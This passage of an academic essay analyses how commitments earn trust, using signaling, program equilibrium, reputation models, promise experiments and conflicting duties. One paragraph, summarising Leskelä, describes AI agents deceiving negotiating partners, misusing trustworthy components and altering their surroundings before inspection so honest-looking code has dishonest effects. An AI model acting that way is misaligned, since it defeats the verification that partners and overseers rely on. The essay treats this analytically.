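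Expected regret isn't always a good guide. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. He resolves to spend a week with them first, showing them how much he loves them. He expects to regret that week for the rest of his life, but he has no trouble forming the intention. Hinchman concludes that the test should be whether, in the future his intention projects, a person would regret having trusted that intention, not whether he actually expects regret.

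Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever he is with. All three can see that he ought to choose one and stick to her. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret breaking his vow, and if he is naturally discontented, he will regret keeping it. Either way he fails Bratman's condition, even though sticking to one commitment would be rational.

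### When a disposition to keep agreements pays

Parfit's traveller can't hide anything. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Whether someone benefits from being disposed to keep agreements then depends on how well others can detect that disposition.

Suppose people meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. A share r of the population are keepers, who cooperate with anyone they take to be another keeper and cheat everyone else. The rest always cheat. Two keepers recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both cheat. A keeper who meets a non-keeper mistakes him for a keeper with probability q, in which case she cooperates while he cheats.

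A keeper's average payoff is

r × [3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r) × [0 × q + (1 − q)] = 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r).

A non-keeper's average payoff is

r × [5q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 + 4qr.

Keeping pays if the first is larger than the second. That requires 2pr > q(1 + 3r), or

p/q > (1 + 3r) / (2r).

When half the population are keepers, p must be more than 2.5 times q for keepers to do better than non-keepers. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, keepers average 1.7 and non-keepers 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, keepers average 1.6 and non-keepers 1.8, because non-keepers gain more from the keepers' mistakes. The ratio of p to q must exceed 6.5 when only one person in ten is a keeper, and it must exceed 2 even when almost everyone is.

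Wapner's estimates for lie detectors show roughly what this requires. Suppose both players take a test in public, and keepers cooperate only if both pass. At 80% accuracy, two keepers both pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A keeper and a non-keeper both pass with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The ratio is 4, so keepers do better than non-keepers if they make up more than a fifth of the population. At 70% accuracy the ratio is 2.33, and keepers must make up more than three-fifths.

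In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's model to include accidental exploitation, which this calculation leaves out when two keepers meet. He also objected that Gauthier's argument may apply only to one person joining a population of people who follow rules without choosing them. This matters because the formula treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. In a population with no keepers, the first person to become one has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose.

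### Signals that opportunists can't afford

Keepers gain from being recognised, and opportunists gain from looking like keepers. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in the job market. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much schooling they have. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Schooling of level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2.

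Suppose employers pay 2 to workers who reach schooling level y and 1 to everyone else, and reaching that level costs more productive workers y/2 and less productive workers y. Schooling then raises a worker's wage by 1, so more productive workers will get it if y/2 is less than 1, and less productive workers won't if y is more than 1. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the schooling teaches them nothing useful. In general, a signal separates honest people from dishonest ones if it costs the honest less than they gain by sending it and costs the dishonest more than they gain.

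This condition is harder for the confidant to satisfy than for Spence's workers. An honest confidant gains 1 from his friend's trust, but an opportunist with a buyer waiting gains 4. A signal that relies on its cost alone would therefore have to cost the honest one less than 1 and the opportunist more than 4. Someone who enjoys volunteering for a confidential helpline might do it for years without much hardship, while an opportunist would find it tedious. But the opportunist would have to find it more than four times as burdensome, and he wouldn't if he enjoyed listening to other people's secrets. A bond doesn't need such a large difference, because it also removes the profit from selling the secret.

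### Emotions and their imitators

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can help make commitments credible. If selling the secret would make a confidant feel guilty enough to cancel the 3 he gains by it, he keeps it without a bond. Guilt also has an advantage over a bond, because the person who would feel it always knows what he has done. The weighing agent can feel guilty about selling a harmless secret but not about giving a genuine warning. Unless he deceives himself, he can tell the two apart, which an outside tribunal would struggle to do.

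A person's conscience can make his promise credible only if his friend knows he has one. Frank argues that feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control, so a person who has them is easier to believe than one who merely describes them. Refusing even to consider what he could gain by betraying his friend may be a similar sign of conscience.

Fessler and Quintelier prefer not to call emotions commitment devices because they think the phrase splits a person into a strategist and a second self whose feelings the strategist uses. They use "device" for something a person does to make a commitment more likely to last. An alcoholic demoted for drinking at work might post the demotion letter on his liquor cabinet, so that he feels the shame again whenever he reaches for a bottle. The letter renews his motive for stopping without adding any external penalty for drinking. A confidant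 could do something similar if he doubted that his own loyalty would last.

Signs of emotion help only while they are hard to copy. *Trust in Signs* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) describes two problems for the trustor. She can't see the qualities that would make someone trustworthy, so she relies on visible signs of them, and she then has to decide whether those signs are genuine. An opportunist can learn a warm manner and a sincere tone more easily than he can produce the memories of a long friendship. As in Spence's condition, a sign is good evidence if honest people can easily show it and opportunists can't.

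When almost everyone is a keeper, people may also stop checking because it seems a waste of effort. If nobody checks, keepers cooperate with everyone, so p and q both equal 1 and their ratio is 1. Keepers do better than opportunists only if the ratio exceeds 2, so opportunists now have the advantage. Frank expected honest people and cheats to continue to coexist for this sort of reason.

### Do promises bind?

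A promise is very easy to make, so by Spence's condition the trustor should learn very little from it. Yet people who make promises in experiments tend to behave better, and researchers have mostly argued about why.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) explained why people keep promises by their guilt about disappointing others. A promise raises the trustor's expectations, so the trustee would feel worse about letting her down. Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested this by pairing some participants with recipients to whom someone else had made a promise. These recipients also had high expectations, but their new partners didn't treat them any better for it. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

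Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, tested the second explanation more directly, with 216 participants in the Netherlands. The trustor could stay out, leaving each player with €5. If she went in, the trustee could either take €14 and leave her with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave her €12 five times out of six. Before the game he wrote her a message, which the experimenters delivered only half the time. He learned whether she had received it before he made his choice, so he knew when a promise couldn't have raised her expectations.

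| | Promised to roll | Made no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 20 of 34 rolled (59%) | 9 of 20 rolled (45%) |
| Message not delivered | 14 of 36 rolled (39%) | 2 of 18 rolled (11%) |

When the message went undelivered, trustees who had made a promise were significantly more likely to roll, although they believed that trustors expected no more of them than of the others. This supports Vanberg's view that a promise binds people even if it has no effect on the person they promised. But only 18 trustees in that condition had made no promise, and participants chose whether to make one, so trustworthy people may simply have promised more often. Ismayilov and Potters reply that, unless breaking an unseen promise bothers him, an untrustworthy person should also promise, because it makes the trustor more likely to go in. The reply assumes that participants thought this strategically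 about a single short message.

Delivering the message raised the figures whether or not it contained a promise, which neither explanation predicts. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that the trustee feels less distant from the trustor once she has received his message.

For the trustor, a promise was useful but weak evidence. Going in brings her €10 on average if the trustee rolls, so it beats the safe €5 only if he rolls more than half the time. Going in was worth about €5.90 after a delivered promise, €4.50 after a message without a promise, and about €3 after no message. Trustors went in 76% of the time after a promise, 55% after a message without one, and 31% after no message. The 14-point difference in how often trustees rolled after delivered messages with and without a promise was too small to be statistically significant. If a friend needs an 80% chance that her secret will be handled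 properly before she confides, a promise that 41% of people break is not enough.

### Programs that read each other

The problems of lying faces and broken promises would disappear if each player could read exactly how the other would decide. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this limiting case in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player hands a computer program to a referee. The programs can read each other's text before they choose a move, and the players can't intervene afterwards. Suppose one player submits this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma above:

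```
Read the other player's program.
If its text is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, cheat.
```

If the other player submits the same text as hers, each program finds a match and cooperates, and both players get 3. If he submits any other text, her program cheats, so he gets 1 if his program also cheats and 0 if it cooperates. He therefore does best to submit the same text, and so does she, which means two selfish players can cooperate in a single game without a bond, reputation or conscience.

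The equilibrium is fragile, though. One extra space in an otherwise identical program makes the texts differ, and both programs cheat. In 2018, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version. His program usually simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations therefore ends once one of them cooperates unconditionally, and the others in the chain copy it. A program that always cheats gains little, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only with that small probability. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) studied conditional commitments more generally.

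The same approach would help the weighing agent. Suppose his friend could read his method as a program. If someone is in serious danger, the program discloses a secret and tells her that it has done so. Otherwise, it stays silent. She could see that the decision doesn't depend on payment, so no buyer could change it. The exception would not make him less credible as long as she could also read how he decides what counts as serious danger. An absolute agent's program would be shorter, but she could predict both agents.

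In practice, she may be unable to read that test. A program can fit on one page and still leave the judgment of danger to a component with billions of learned numerical settings. She would then have the complete code but know little about which cases it would treat as dangerous. Even a clear test depends on its inputs, and an opportunist might get a secret disclosed by feeding in a false alarm.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers whether artificial agents that bargain with one another could establish trust. Leskelä thinks that systems trained in large, complex environments may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, rather than having the compact, inspectable designs that early writers on AI safety often pictured. They might be worse at establishing trust than people, who share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together.

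Better tools for interpreting such systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Leskelä argues that an agent's decisions can be explainable without its behavior in a particular negotiation being predictable or verifiable, especially if the agent is more capable than its partner or is trying to deceive that partner. An agent made of separate parts might use a trustworthy part for an underhanded purpose. It might also have changed its surroundings before allowing inspection, so that honest-looking code has dishonest effects.

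Leskelä considers having a much more powerful arbitrator verify agreements, which the agents would build together so that none of them could secretly bias it. But greater intelligence may not be enough. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and after years of work, researchers still struggled to explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons. Leskelä expects that even a powerful arbitrator would have to judge an agent's honesty partly from its origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. A less demanding arrangement would rely on agents that already have reason to trust each other. If A can read B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, then A and C can use B to verify their agreements.

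## How a record earns trust for a fixed rule

A friend who can't tell what her confidant intends can still ask how he has treated other people's secrets. The earlier calculation, in which one clean report was enough to persuade a doubtful friend to confide, assumed that an opportunist takes every offer. But an opportunist who knows that future friends will check his record has a reason to turn some offers down. The value of a record therefore depends on how long he is better off refusing.

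### The chain-store paradox

Game theorists first studied this problem using a chain store that faces potential rivals one after another. If a rival stays out, it earns 0 and the chain earns more than 1. If it enters and the chain accommodates it, the rival earns b, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain earns 0. If the chain starts a price war instead, each earns 1 less.

In 1978, Reinhard Selten showed that a chain store can't frighten later rivals by fighting early ones if everybody knows the payoffs and the number of rivals. When the last rival enters, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it accommodates. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last one, so the chain accommodates both, and so on back to the first. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 9*, a set of MIT lecture notes, why economists called this a paradox. If the chain has fought each of the first 100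 rivals, the 101st should still enter according to the theory, even though the theory wrongly predicted that the chain would accommodate the first 100.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain prefers fighting. Such a chain is a commitment type, which follows one policy every time, even when it could gain by departing from it. An ordinary chain can now imitate this type by fighting, but if it ever accommodates a rival, it reveals that it is ordinary and all later rivals enter. In equilibrium, a rival with n rivals left to play, counting itself, stays out if the probability of the fighting type is above bⁿ. With b = 1/2 and a probability of 1/10, only the last three rivals might enter. Even with a probability of one in a thousand, rivals stay out while more than ten remain.

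Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same issue of the journal. They found that a price war that loses money on its own can pay for itself by deterring other rivals. Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the chain may fight to keep up its reputation even when every rival knows the chain would rather accommodate, if the rivals aren't sure that the others know this too.

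A confidant can build a reputation in the same way. Suppose a known number of friends will come to him one at a time, and each can see how he treated the friends before her. He can always find a buyer for a secret, and he gets 1 if he keeps it and 4 if he sells it. Each friend wants at least an 80% chance that he will keep hers. He is an absolute agent with probability p and an opportunist otherwise.

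1. The last friend knows that an opportunist will sell her secret, so she confides only if p is at least 0.8.
2. Suppose p is below 0.8 when the second-to-last friend arrives. If an opportunist always kept her secret, keeping it would prove nothing, the last friend would say nothing, and he would have given up 3 for no reason. If he always sold it, a kept secret would prove him loyal, and he would do better to keep this one and sell the next (1 + 4 is more than 4). So he keeps it just often enough that doing so raises p to exactly 0.8.
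3. By Bayes' rule, this friend's secret is safe with probability p/0.8. That is at least 0.8 if p is at least 0.64, or 0.8².
4. The same argument applies to each earlier friend, so a friend with n left, counting herself, confides if p is at least 0.8ⁿ.

If friends initially think there is a 5% chance that he is an absolute agent, they confide as long as at least 14 of them are still to come, because 0.8¹⁴ (about 0.044) is below 5% and 0.8¹³ (about 0.055) is above it.

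The prediction depends on which unusual type people think a player might be. Wolitzky describes a related result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If there is a small chance that each player is committed to tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, both cooperate until the last few rounds. But a small chance that a chain store always accommodates changes nothing. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that a suitably chosen type can support a wide range of outcomes.

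### How often trustors can doubt him

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this difficulty by asking how badly a patient player could do, rather than exactly what everyone would do. They assumed that people give some probability to the type he would most like to be taken for. The confidant can choose between two fixed rules. He would get 1 from each friend if they were sure that he always kept secrets, and nothing if they were sure that he always sold them. His Stackelberg payoff, the most he could earn if people were sure that he followed a fixed rule, is therefore 1.

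Suppose a new friend now arrives every month, without end, and each cares only about her own secret. Suppose also that everyone can see each month whether he kept to his rule, even if that month's friend told him nothing, as they could if he also held other people's secrets. Breaches are easier to make visible when a promise is absolute than when it has exceptions.

Write μ for the current belief that he is an absolute agent and P for the overall chance that he will keep to the rule this month. An absolute agent certainly will, so when he does, Bayes' rule gives

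new μ = (1 × μ) / P.

If this month's friend doubts him, P is below 0.8, so μ grows by a factor of more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. If she trusts him, μ either rises or stays where it is. It can't rise above 1. After K doubtful months in which he kept to the rule, therefore,

μ₀ × 1.25ᴷ ≤ 1, or K ≤ log(μ₀) / log(0.8),

where μ₀ is the belief they started with. For a starting belief of 0.05 the limit is 13.4, so friends can doubt him at most 13 times. For 0.01 it is 20.6, so they can doubt him at most 20 times. Cutting the starting belief to 0.001 raises the number only to 30. Friends may also suspect him of being any number of other odd types without affecting the limit.

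The doubts could be spread over many years, but they hurt him most if they all come at the start. Suppose he values a payoff next month at 0.99 of the same payoff today. If he gets nothing for 13 months and 1 every month after that, his average payoff, weighted in this way, is 0.99¹³, or about 0.88. An opportunist could always choose to keep every secret, so no equilibrium can give him less than this. He may earn more by doing something else, so he won't necessarily keep every secret. If he valued next month's payoff at only 0.9 of today's, this minimum would fall to about 0.25.

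The limit also depends on the friends being different people, or at least thinking only about the present month. A single friend who looks further ahead might suspect that he will behave well until she starts confiding in him and then turn on her. Wolitzky notes that even a long run of good months may never persuade her otherwise, because they show only how he behaves while she holds back.

### When no trust means no record

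A confidant usually can't build a record of keeping secrets if nobody confides in him. Suppose friends give him a 5% chance of being an absolute agent and expect an opportunist to sell their secrets. Confiding is then worth 5 × 0.05 − 4, or −3.75, so the first friend says nothing. The second friend knows no more than the first did, so she says nothing either. He never gets a chance to raise their belief above 5%, and friends can go on doubting him forever.

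Levine and Fudenberg acknowledged that their result needs modifying when players don't move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. A loyal confidant and a disloyal one look identical if nobody tells either of them a secret. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because a rival that doubts the store will fight enters the market and gives it the chance to do so.

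When the number of friends is known, whether anyone confides depends on that number. If at least 14 are to come, the first can work out that even an opportunist would want to protect his reputation, so she confides. If there are only 13, nobody ever does. An endless series has no last friend to reason back from. Pei (2021) observes in *Trust and betrayals* that in such a series, a patient trustee's guaranteed payoff falls to zero if people see his conduct only when somebody trusts him.

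A record may also be too short. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, cites studies of the markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where buyers expect poor quality year after year and sellers have little reason to supply anything better. In his model, each buyer sees what every earlier buyer chose but only the seller's last few actions. Buyers may then learn so slowly that even a very patient seller earns next to nothing from good behaviour. Patience makes this worse. A patient seller will supply good quality for even a small chance of winning the next buyer's trust, so he can keep behaving well while trust grows very slowly.

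Inspecting a small share of current products and certifying the good ones would remove this bad equilibrium, provided that nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to a bad product. Letting buyers see a somewhat longer stretch of the record would not remove it, nor would telling them only which products failed the inspection.

A trustee may also go out of business before he has won people over. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* examines games in which other people's choices affect whether the game continues, as when a rival's successful entry drives out the incumbent. If each doubting customer created a 10% risk of closing a firm, only about a quarter of firms would survive 13 of them, so a guarantee that starts after the thirteenth would be worth little. In the paper's model, reputation can still secure a good payoff, but only if building one is worthwhile for the trustee and others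 believe he will build one whenever it is worthwhile.

### Why a good record doesn't prove good motives

Suppose the confidant expects exactly 100 friends, who at first think there is a 5% chance that he is an absolute agent. For the first 86 friends, an opportunist keeps every secret, because he would gain less from selling one than he would lose if later friends stopped trusting him. Since both types are certain to keep these secrets, P is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. After 86 kept secrets, the 87th friend still thinks there is a 95% chance that he is an opportunist.

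She confides anyway, because her secret is about 91% safe. From then on he sometimes sells secrets. Each secret he keeps now slightly raises the belief that he is committed, because an opportunist might have sold it. If he reaches the last friend and she confides in him, he certainly sells her secret. His long record accurately predicted how he would treat the next friend for most of the series, but it gave almost no evidence of his motives. Wolitzky notes that in the Levine–Fudenberg result, too, a trustee who always follows the rule convinces others that he will keep following it, but not necessarily that he is committed to it.

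This matters most when the stakes change. Suppose an opportunist expects a friend every month forever and values each month's payoff at 0.99 of the previous one's. The trust he would lose by selling a friend's secret is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 99. He turns down a buyer who offers him an extra 3, and so does an absolute agent. If a buyer unexpectedly offers an extra 100, the opportunist sells and the absolute agent doesn't. A friend can't tell from years of refused small offers which of the two she has, and she would need to know this before sharing an unusually valuable secret.

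### Reputations that fade

So far, friends have been able to see every breach. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied what happens when friends see only unreliable signs of a breach. In their model, any conduct can produce any sign, but some conduct makes certain signs more likely. They proved that a trustee who isn't committed can't indefinitely keep up a reputation for something he wouldn't do in a single encounter, and that friends almost certainly learn eventually that he isn't committed.

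Suppose a secret gets out 5% of the time if the confidant keeps it, perhaps because somebody overheard, and 50% of the time if he sells it. Friends are 99% sure that he is an absolute agent and expect an opportunist to sell. He sells one secret, and it gets out. Their belief falls to

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

That is still above 0.8, so the next friend confides in him, and the sale has done him hardly any harm. The better his reputation, the less a single leak can hurt it and the more he is tempted to sell. But a second leak straight afterwards would cut the belief to about 0.5, and over the years secrets told to him would get out more often than those told to a loyal confidant.

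If friends could see every sale of a secret, an agent who only pretended to follow an absolute rule would be exposed by his first sale, and the fear of losing everyone's trust could keep him honest permanently. Accidental leaks remove that fear because he can pass off a sale as an accident. They also hurt an agent who really follows the rule, but his reputation never falls on average.

This only appears to contradict the guarantee that a patient trustee will do well, which Fudenberg and Levine extended to noisy observation in 1992. Cripps and colleagues explain that the two results cover different periods. The guarantee concerns the average payoff he expects at the start, when a patient trustee can look forward to a long and profitable run. The fading happens eventually, however patient he is, and it hurts the friends who come to him late.

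Yet people seem to care about their reputations in relationships that have lasted for decades. Cripps and colleagues suggest that something must keep renewing the uncertainty about who the trustee is, such as a firm changing hands. Wolitzky reports a 2012 result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson that even a small, constant chance of such a change restores lasting reputations.

Forgetting can have a similar effect. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, trustors see only a limited stretch of the past, and their trust grows with the time since the last abuse. But a clean visible record is a warning, because that is when the trustee exploits them as much as he can, and the cycle starts again.

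### When every type is tempted

All these models include a player who never gives in to temptation, but Pei's *Trust and betrayals* has no such player. A patient seller meets an endless series of buyers. Every type of seller would gain by cheating a buyer who trusts her, and the types differ only in how much they would gain.

Suppose a confidant is one of two kinds, and either kind can sell a secret for 4. The more loyal kind gets 3 from keeping it and the less loyal kind gets 1, so both are tempted to sell. Friends see what happened to every secret earlier friends told him, but they don't know which kind he is.

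If they knew, neither could average more than his payoff from keeping secrets, which is 3 for the more loyal one and 1 for the less loyal one. Friends confide only if he might keep the secret, so always keeping it must be one of his best strategies. Both would do better if they could commit to keeping exactly 80% of secrets, just enough for friends to confide, and selling the rest. The less loyal one would then average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6, and the more loyal one 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4, or 3.2. These are their Stackelberg payoffs when they can mix keeping and selling.

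Pei works out how close they can get when friends are uncertain:

1. The more loyal confidant has nobody better to imitate, so he still can't average more than 3.
2. If he keeps 80% of the secrets he hears, he gets 3.2 for each one. Friends must therefore confide no more than 3/3.2, or 93.75%, of the time.
3. The less loyal one can imitate him and get 1.6 on the same 93.75% of occasions, which comes to 1.5.

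So the less loyal confidant can earn up to 1.5 when people are unsure about him, compared with 1 if they knew what he was. He benefits from the more loyal confidant's better behaviour, but he falls short of 1.6 because the more loyal one is tempted too. Friends can see whether a confidant sold a secret but not how likely he was to sell it, so they sometimes have to withhold their trust to stop him selling too often. If the more loyal confidant had almost nothing to gain by selling, the less loyal one could get close to 1.6.

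The two approaches differ on whether a confidant can recover from a betrayal. If the only commitment type is an absolute agent and everyone can see breaches, one sale destroys his reputation for good. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a sale lowers his reputation, but he can rebuild it by keeping secrets. Friends eventually stop learning about him, and by then he has either a perfect reputation or too many sales behind him.

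Commitment types also behave the same way every month, but neither of Pei's confidants does in the equilibria that are best for them. If the more loyal one were always willing either to sell a secret or to keep it, selling every time would suit him as well as anything else. The less loyal one, who gains more from selling, would then always sell. Friends would soon notice and stop confiding in him, so he couldn't earn 1.5.

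An earlier version, *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020), derives predictions that a researcher could check against a single confidant's record. A third confidant, for example, might get 2 from keeping a secret. In the best equilibria for the confidants, with later months counting for slightly less, he keeps a secret about 75% of the time, sells one about 19% of the time, and hears nothing the other 6%. He keeps four of every five secrets he hears, so his friends gain almost nothing from knowing him, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 is zero.

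Which approach fits better depends partly on whether anyone is immune to temptation. Pei doubts that a type who mixes in fixed proportions forever is plausible, because such a type would have to be indifferent to everything that could happen in the game. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) defend commitment types more generally in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, showing that any finitely repeated game with such types is equivalent to one in which people are only uncertain about each other's payoffs. An absolute agent could then be someone whose payoffs make keeping his word worthwhile every time.

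Pei's model can't rule out equilibria in which nobody trusts the confidant. Models with commitment types can rule them out if everyone sees his conduct even when nobody trusts him. When friends can test him only by confiding in him, neither approach guarantees that anyone will be the first to confide.

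## What happens when commitments conflict

So far the absolute agent has had one commitment, and only money has tempted him to break it. Most people have several commitments, and sometimes they can't keep them all.

### Two absolute duties

Suppose the confidant has two absolute rules, never to reveal a secret and never to lie. A friend who is hiding from her violent ex-husband tells him she is at her sister's house. The ex-husband asks him whether she is there. "No" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal the secret. Silence would not be a lie, but if he normally answers such questions, it would also reveal the secret.

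He can avoid this by never answering questions about where his friends are, even when he has nothing to hide. He is then equally likely to be silent wherever she is, so by Bayes' rule the ex-husband learns nothing. This works because both rules are prohibitions, and people can usually obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. It fails once a rule requires action. If he has also sworn to warn anyone in danger, and he learns of a danger from a secret, he has to break one of his rules. Unlike a prohibition, a rule that requires action can even conflict with itself, since a man who always keeps his promises may have promised to be in two places at once.

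An absolutist can reply by ranking his duties. If keeping secrets always comes before giving warnings, however many warnings he has to leave out, he knows what to do when the two conflict. John Rawls called this kind of ranking lexical priority. But only the duty at the top is still absolute, and people who were counting on a warning will get one only if it doesn't reveal a secret.

### What a single rule leaves unprotected

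An agent with one absolute prohibition faces no conflicts, because nothing else counts for him. Suppose he must never reveal a secret. A friend confides that she has been taking pills she bought illegally, and a week later she collapses. When the paramedics ask what she took, he says nothing, although the secret was hers and the answer might save her life.

Outsiders are worse off still, because they never agreed to his rule. The friend gains 1 when the confidant handles a secret as they agreed. If silence in the dangerous 10% of cases harms somebody else by 30, the average harm is 3 per secret. The arrangement then does three times as much harm as good, even though the confidant is completely reliable.

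Cook (2017) says that perhaps the most common criticism of absolute moral rules is that they allow a catastrophe whenever only a breach could prevent it. Some absolutists accept that consequence. They could add that the friend asked for silence, not general protection, and that doctors and the police can look after other interests. That answer is fair when other people know about the danger, but often only the confidant does. He could instead narrow his promise, for instance by excluding emergencies that threaten his friend's life. Each exclusion protects another interest but brings him closer to the weighing agent's conditional policy.

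### Exploiting a known rule

Suppose an employee is stealing from his firm and notices that the confidant, who works with him, is about to find out. He asks the confidant to keep a secret, then confesses. The confidant would have reported the theft if he had discovered it himself, but because he learned of it in confidence, his rule forbids him to report it.

The confidant could refuse to hear a secret until he knows roughly what it concerns, or promise silence only about things he couldn't have learned another way. These precautions would stop the thief without adding an exception for serious harm.

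The absolute agent's rule of never revealing a secret also protects him from extortion. Suppose an outsider would gain 5 by learning a secret and lose 2 by making a believable threat against a third party. The threat is worthwhile if the confidant will give in more than 40% of the time. The absolute agent never gives in, so the outsider has no reason to threaten anyone. The weighing agent will speak if the outsider puts somebody in serious danger. He could announce that he ignores threats made to extract a secret, but then he must be prepared to let someone come to harm if an outsider doesn't believe him.

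### When the instructions run out

Even a trustee who wants to do what he promised may be unable to tell from the promise what he should do. In a case from Shemmer, you agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours and warn them that you have to catch a train to London soon afterwards for an important meeting. They don't come back on time. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour you don't know well, or take her with you.

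In another of Shemmer's cases, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to the Clarkes at 39 Marlborough Road. The Clarkes may have moved down the street or to Dubai, or a trembling child may open the door and say that her parents never came home last night. Limor could tell Deedee to bring the package back if anything goes wrong, but if somebody has attached a bomb to it, Deedee might have just enough time to return it to Limor before it explodes. Shemmer concludes that any catch-all instruction will sometimes have results the trustor doesn't want.

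He considers five standards for a trustee who faces unforeseen circumstances and can't contact the trustor:

1. Any action is as trustworthy as any other.
2. Complete the task as far as possible.
3. Do what morality requires.
4. Do what is best for the trustor's well-being.
5. Do what the trustor would have wanted, to achieve her aim, had she foreseen the circumstances.

Shemmer uses an example to reject the idea that someone who can't carry out a promise as planned may do whatever she likes instead. Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks Deedee to buy expensive flowers for Samir in Jerusalem, but Samir dies before the flowers arrive. If Deedee throws them away and goes to the cinema, she has let Limor down, although she never promised anything about this situation. She could have offered the flowers to Samir's children.

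Completing as much of the task as possible can also be a mistake. If your boss sends you out for four pastries for four important guests and the bakery has only three left, it may be better to bring none than to offend one guest. Morality is the wrong standard because criminals can trust each other too. A hired killer who can't reach his victim ought morally to tell the police about the plot, but that would break his boss's trust. Well-being is also the wrong standard. If Limor asks Deedee for yogurt with 3% fat and the shop has only fat-free and 5%, Deedee isn't being trustworthy if she buys the fat-free because it is healthier, knowing that Limor dislikes it, even if she is right about Limor's health.

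That leaves what the trustor would have wanted, which Shemmer qualifies in two ways. First, the trustor might have wanted too much. If Deedee agreed to drive three miles and then finds the address is forty miles away, she can refuse without being untrustworthy, provided she would also have refused if Limor had asked for forty miles at the start. Her refusal has to make sense given her own concerns, and it can't come from prejudice against Limor. Second, Deedee may take later changes into account, such as a broken leg.

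The trustor's judgement may also have been poor. Dora is already drunk when she gives Frieda her car keys to hold until the end of a party. By then she is even drunker and wants them back. Frieda should consider what a sober Dora would want. But a trustee shouldn't always act for an improved version of the trustor. Suppose Cyrano's friend loses the flamboyant love letter he was taking to Roxane. He shouldn't give her the message in dull prose on the grounds that a wiser Cyrano would be more modest. Under Shemmer's final standard, the trustee should therefore idealise the trustor only in ways she would have accepted when she entrusted the task.

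The friend who collapsed probably wouldn't have wanted her confidant to stay silent. If she had explicitly asked for silence even in an emergency, the confidant wouldn't need to guess what she wanted. An absolutist could point out that silence is much easier than delivering a package, because a confidant can stay silent in circumstances nobody foresaw, but that doesn't mean the friend would want silence in those circumstances.

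Shemmer's standard only partly supports the weighing agent, since it concerns what the trustor would have wanted, not what would protect other people. It does help him by limiting what she can demand. If they never discussed dangerous secrets, and he would have refused to keep one had she asked, he isn't untrustworthy for refusing now. However, an opportunist can also say "you would have wanted me to". Shemmer accepts that such wishes are often hard to know, and suggests that friends make better trustees partly because they know each other's wishes.

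### Absolute rules under risk

An agent with an absolute duty may not know whether a particular act would break it. Suppose he has promised to keep a friend's secret. Almost any remark about her might help a listener guess it. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways an absolutist could deal with such risks. If he avoids every act that has any chance of breaking the duty, he can hardly do anything, because the chance is almost never exactly zero. If he avoids only acts that are certain to break it, the duty will almost never apply. He might therefore set a threshold, such as making only remarks he is at least 95% sure won't reveal the secret.

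Suppose he is considering two remarks, each with an independent 96% chance of being safe. Either remark passes on its own, but together they fail because the chance that both are safe is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. If he made seventeen such remarks, he would be slightly more likely than not to give the secret away.

Huemer objects that this violates a plausible principle. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, it should be acceptable to do both. Smith and Jackson raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You believe you should kill deliberate attackers to save their victims but must never kill someone who is causing the danger innocently.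 If each skier's chance of being innocent is just below your threshold, you should shoot each of them but not both.

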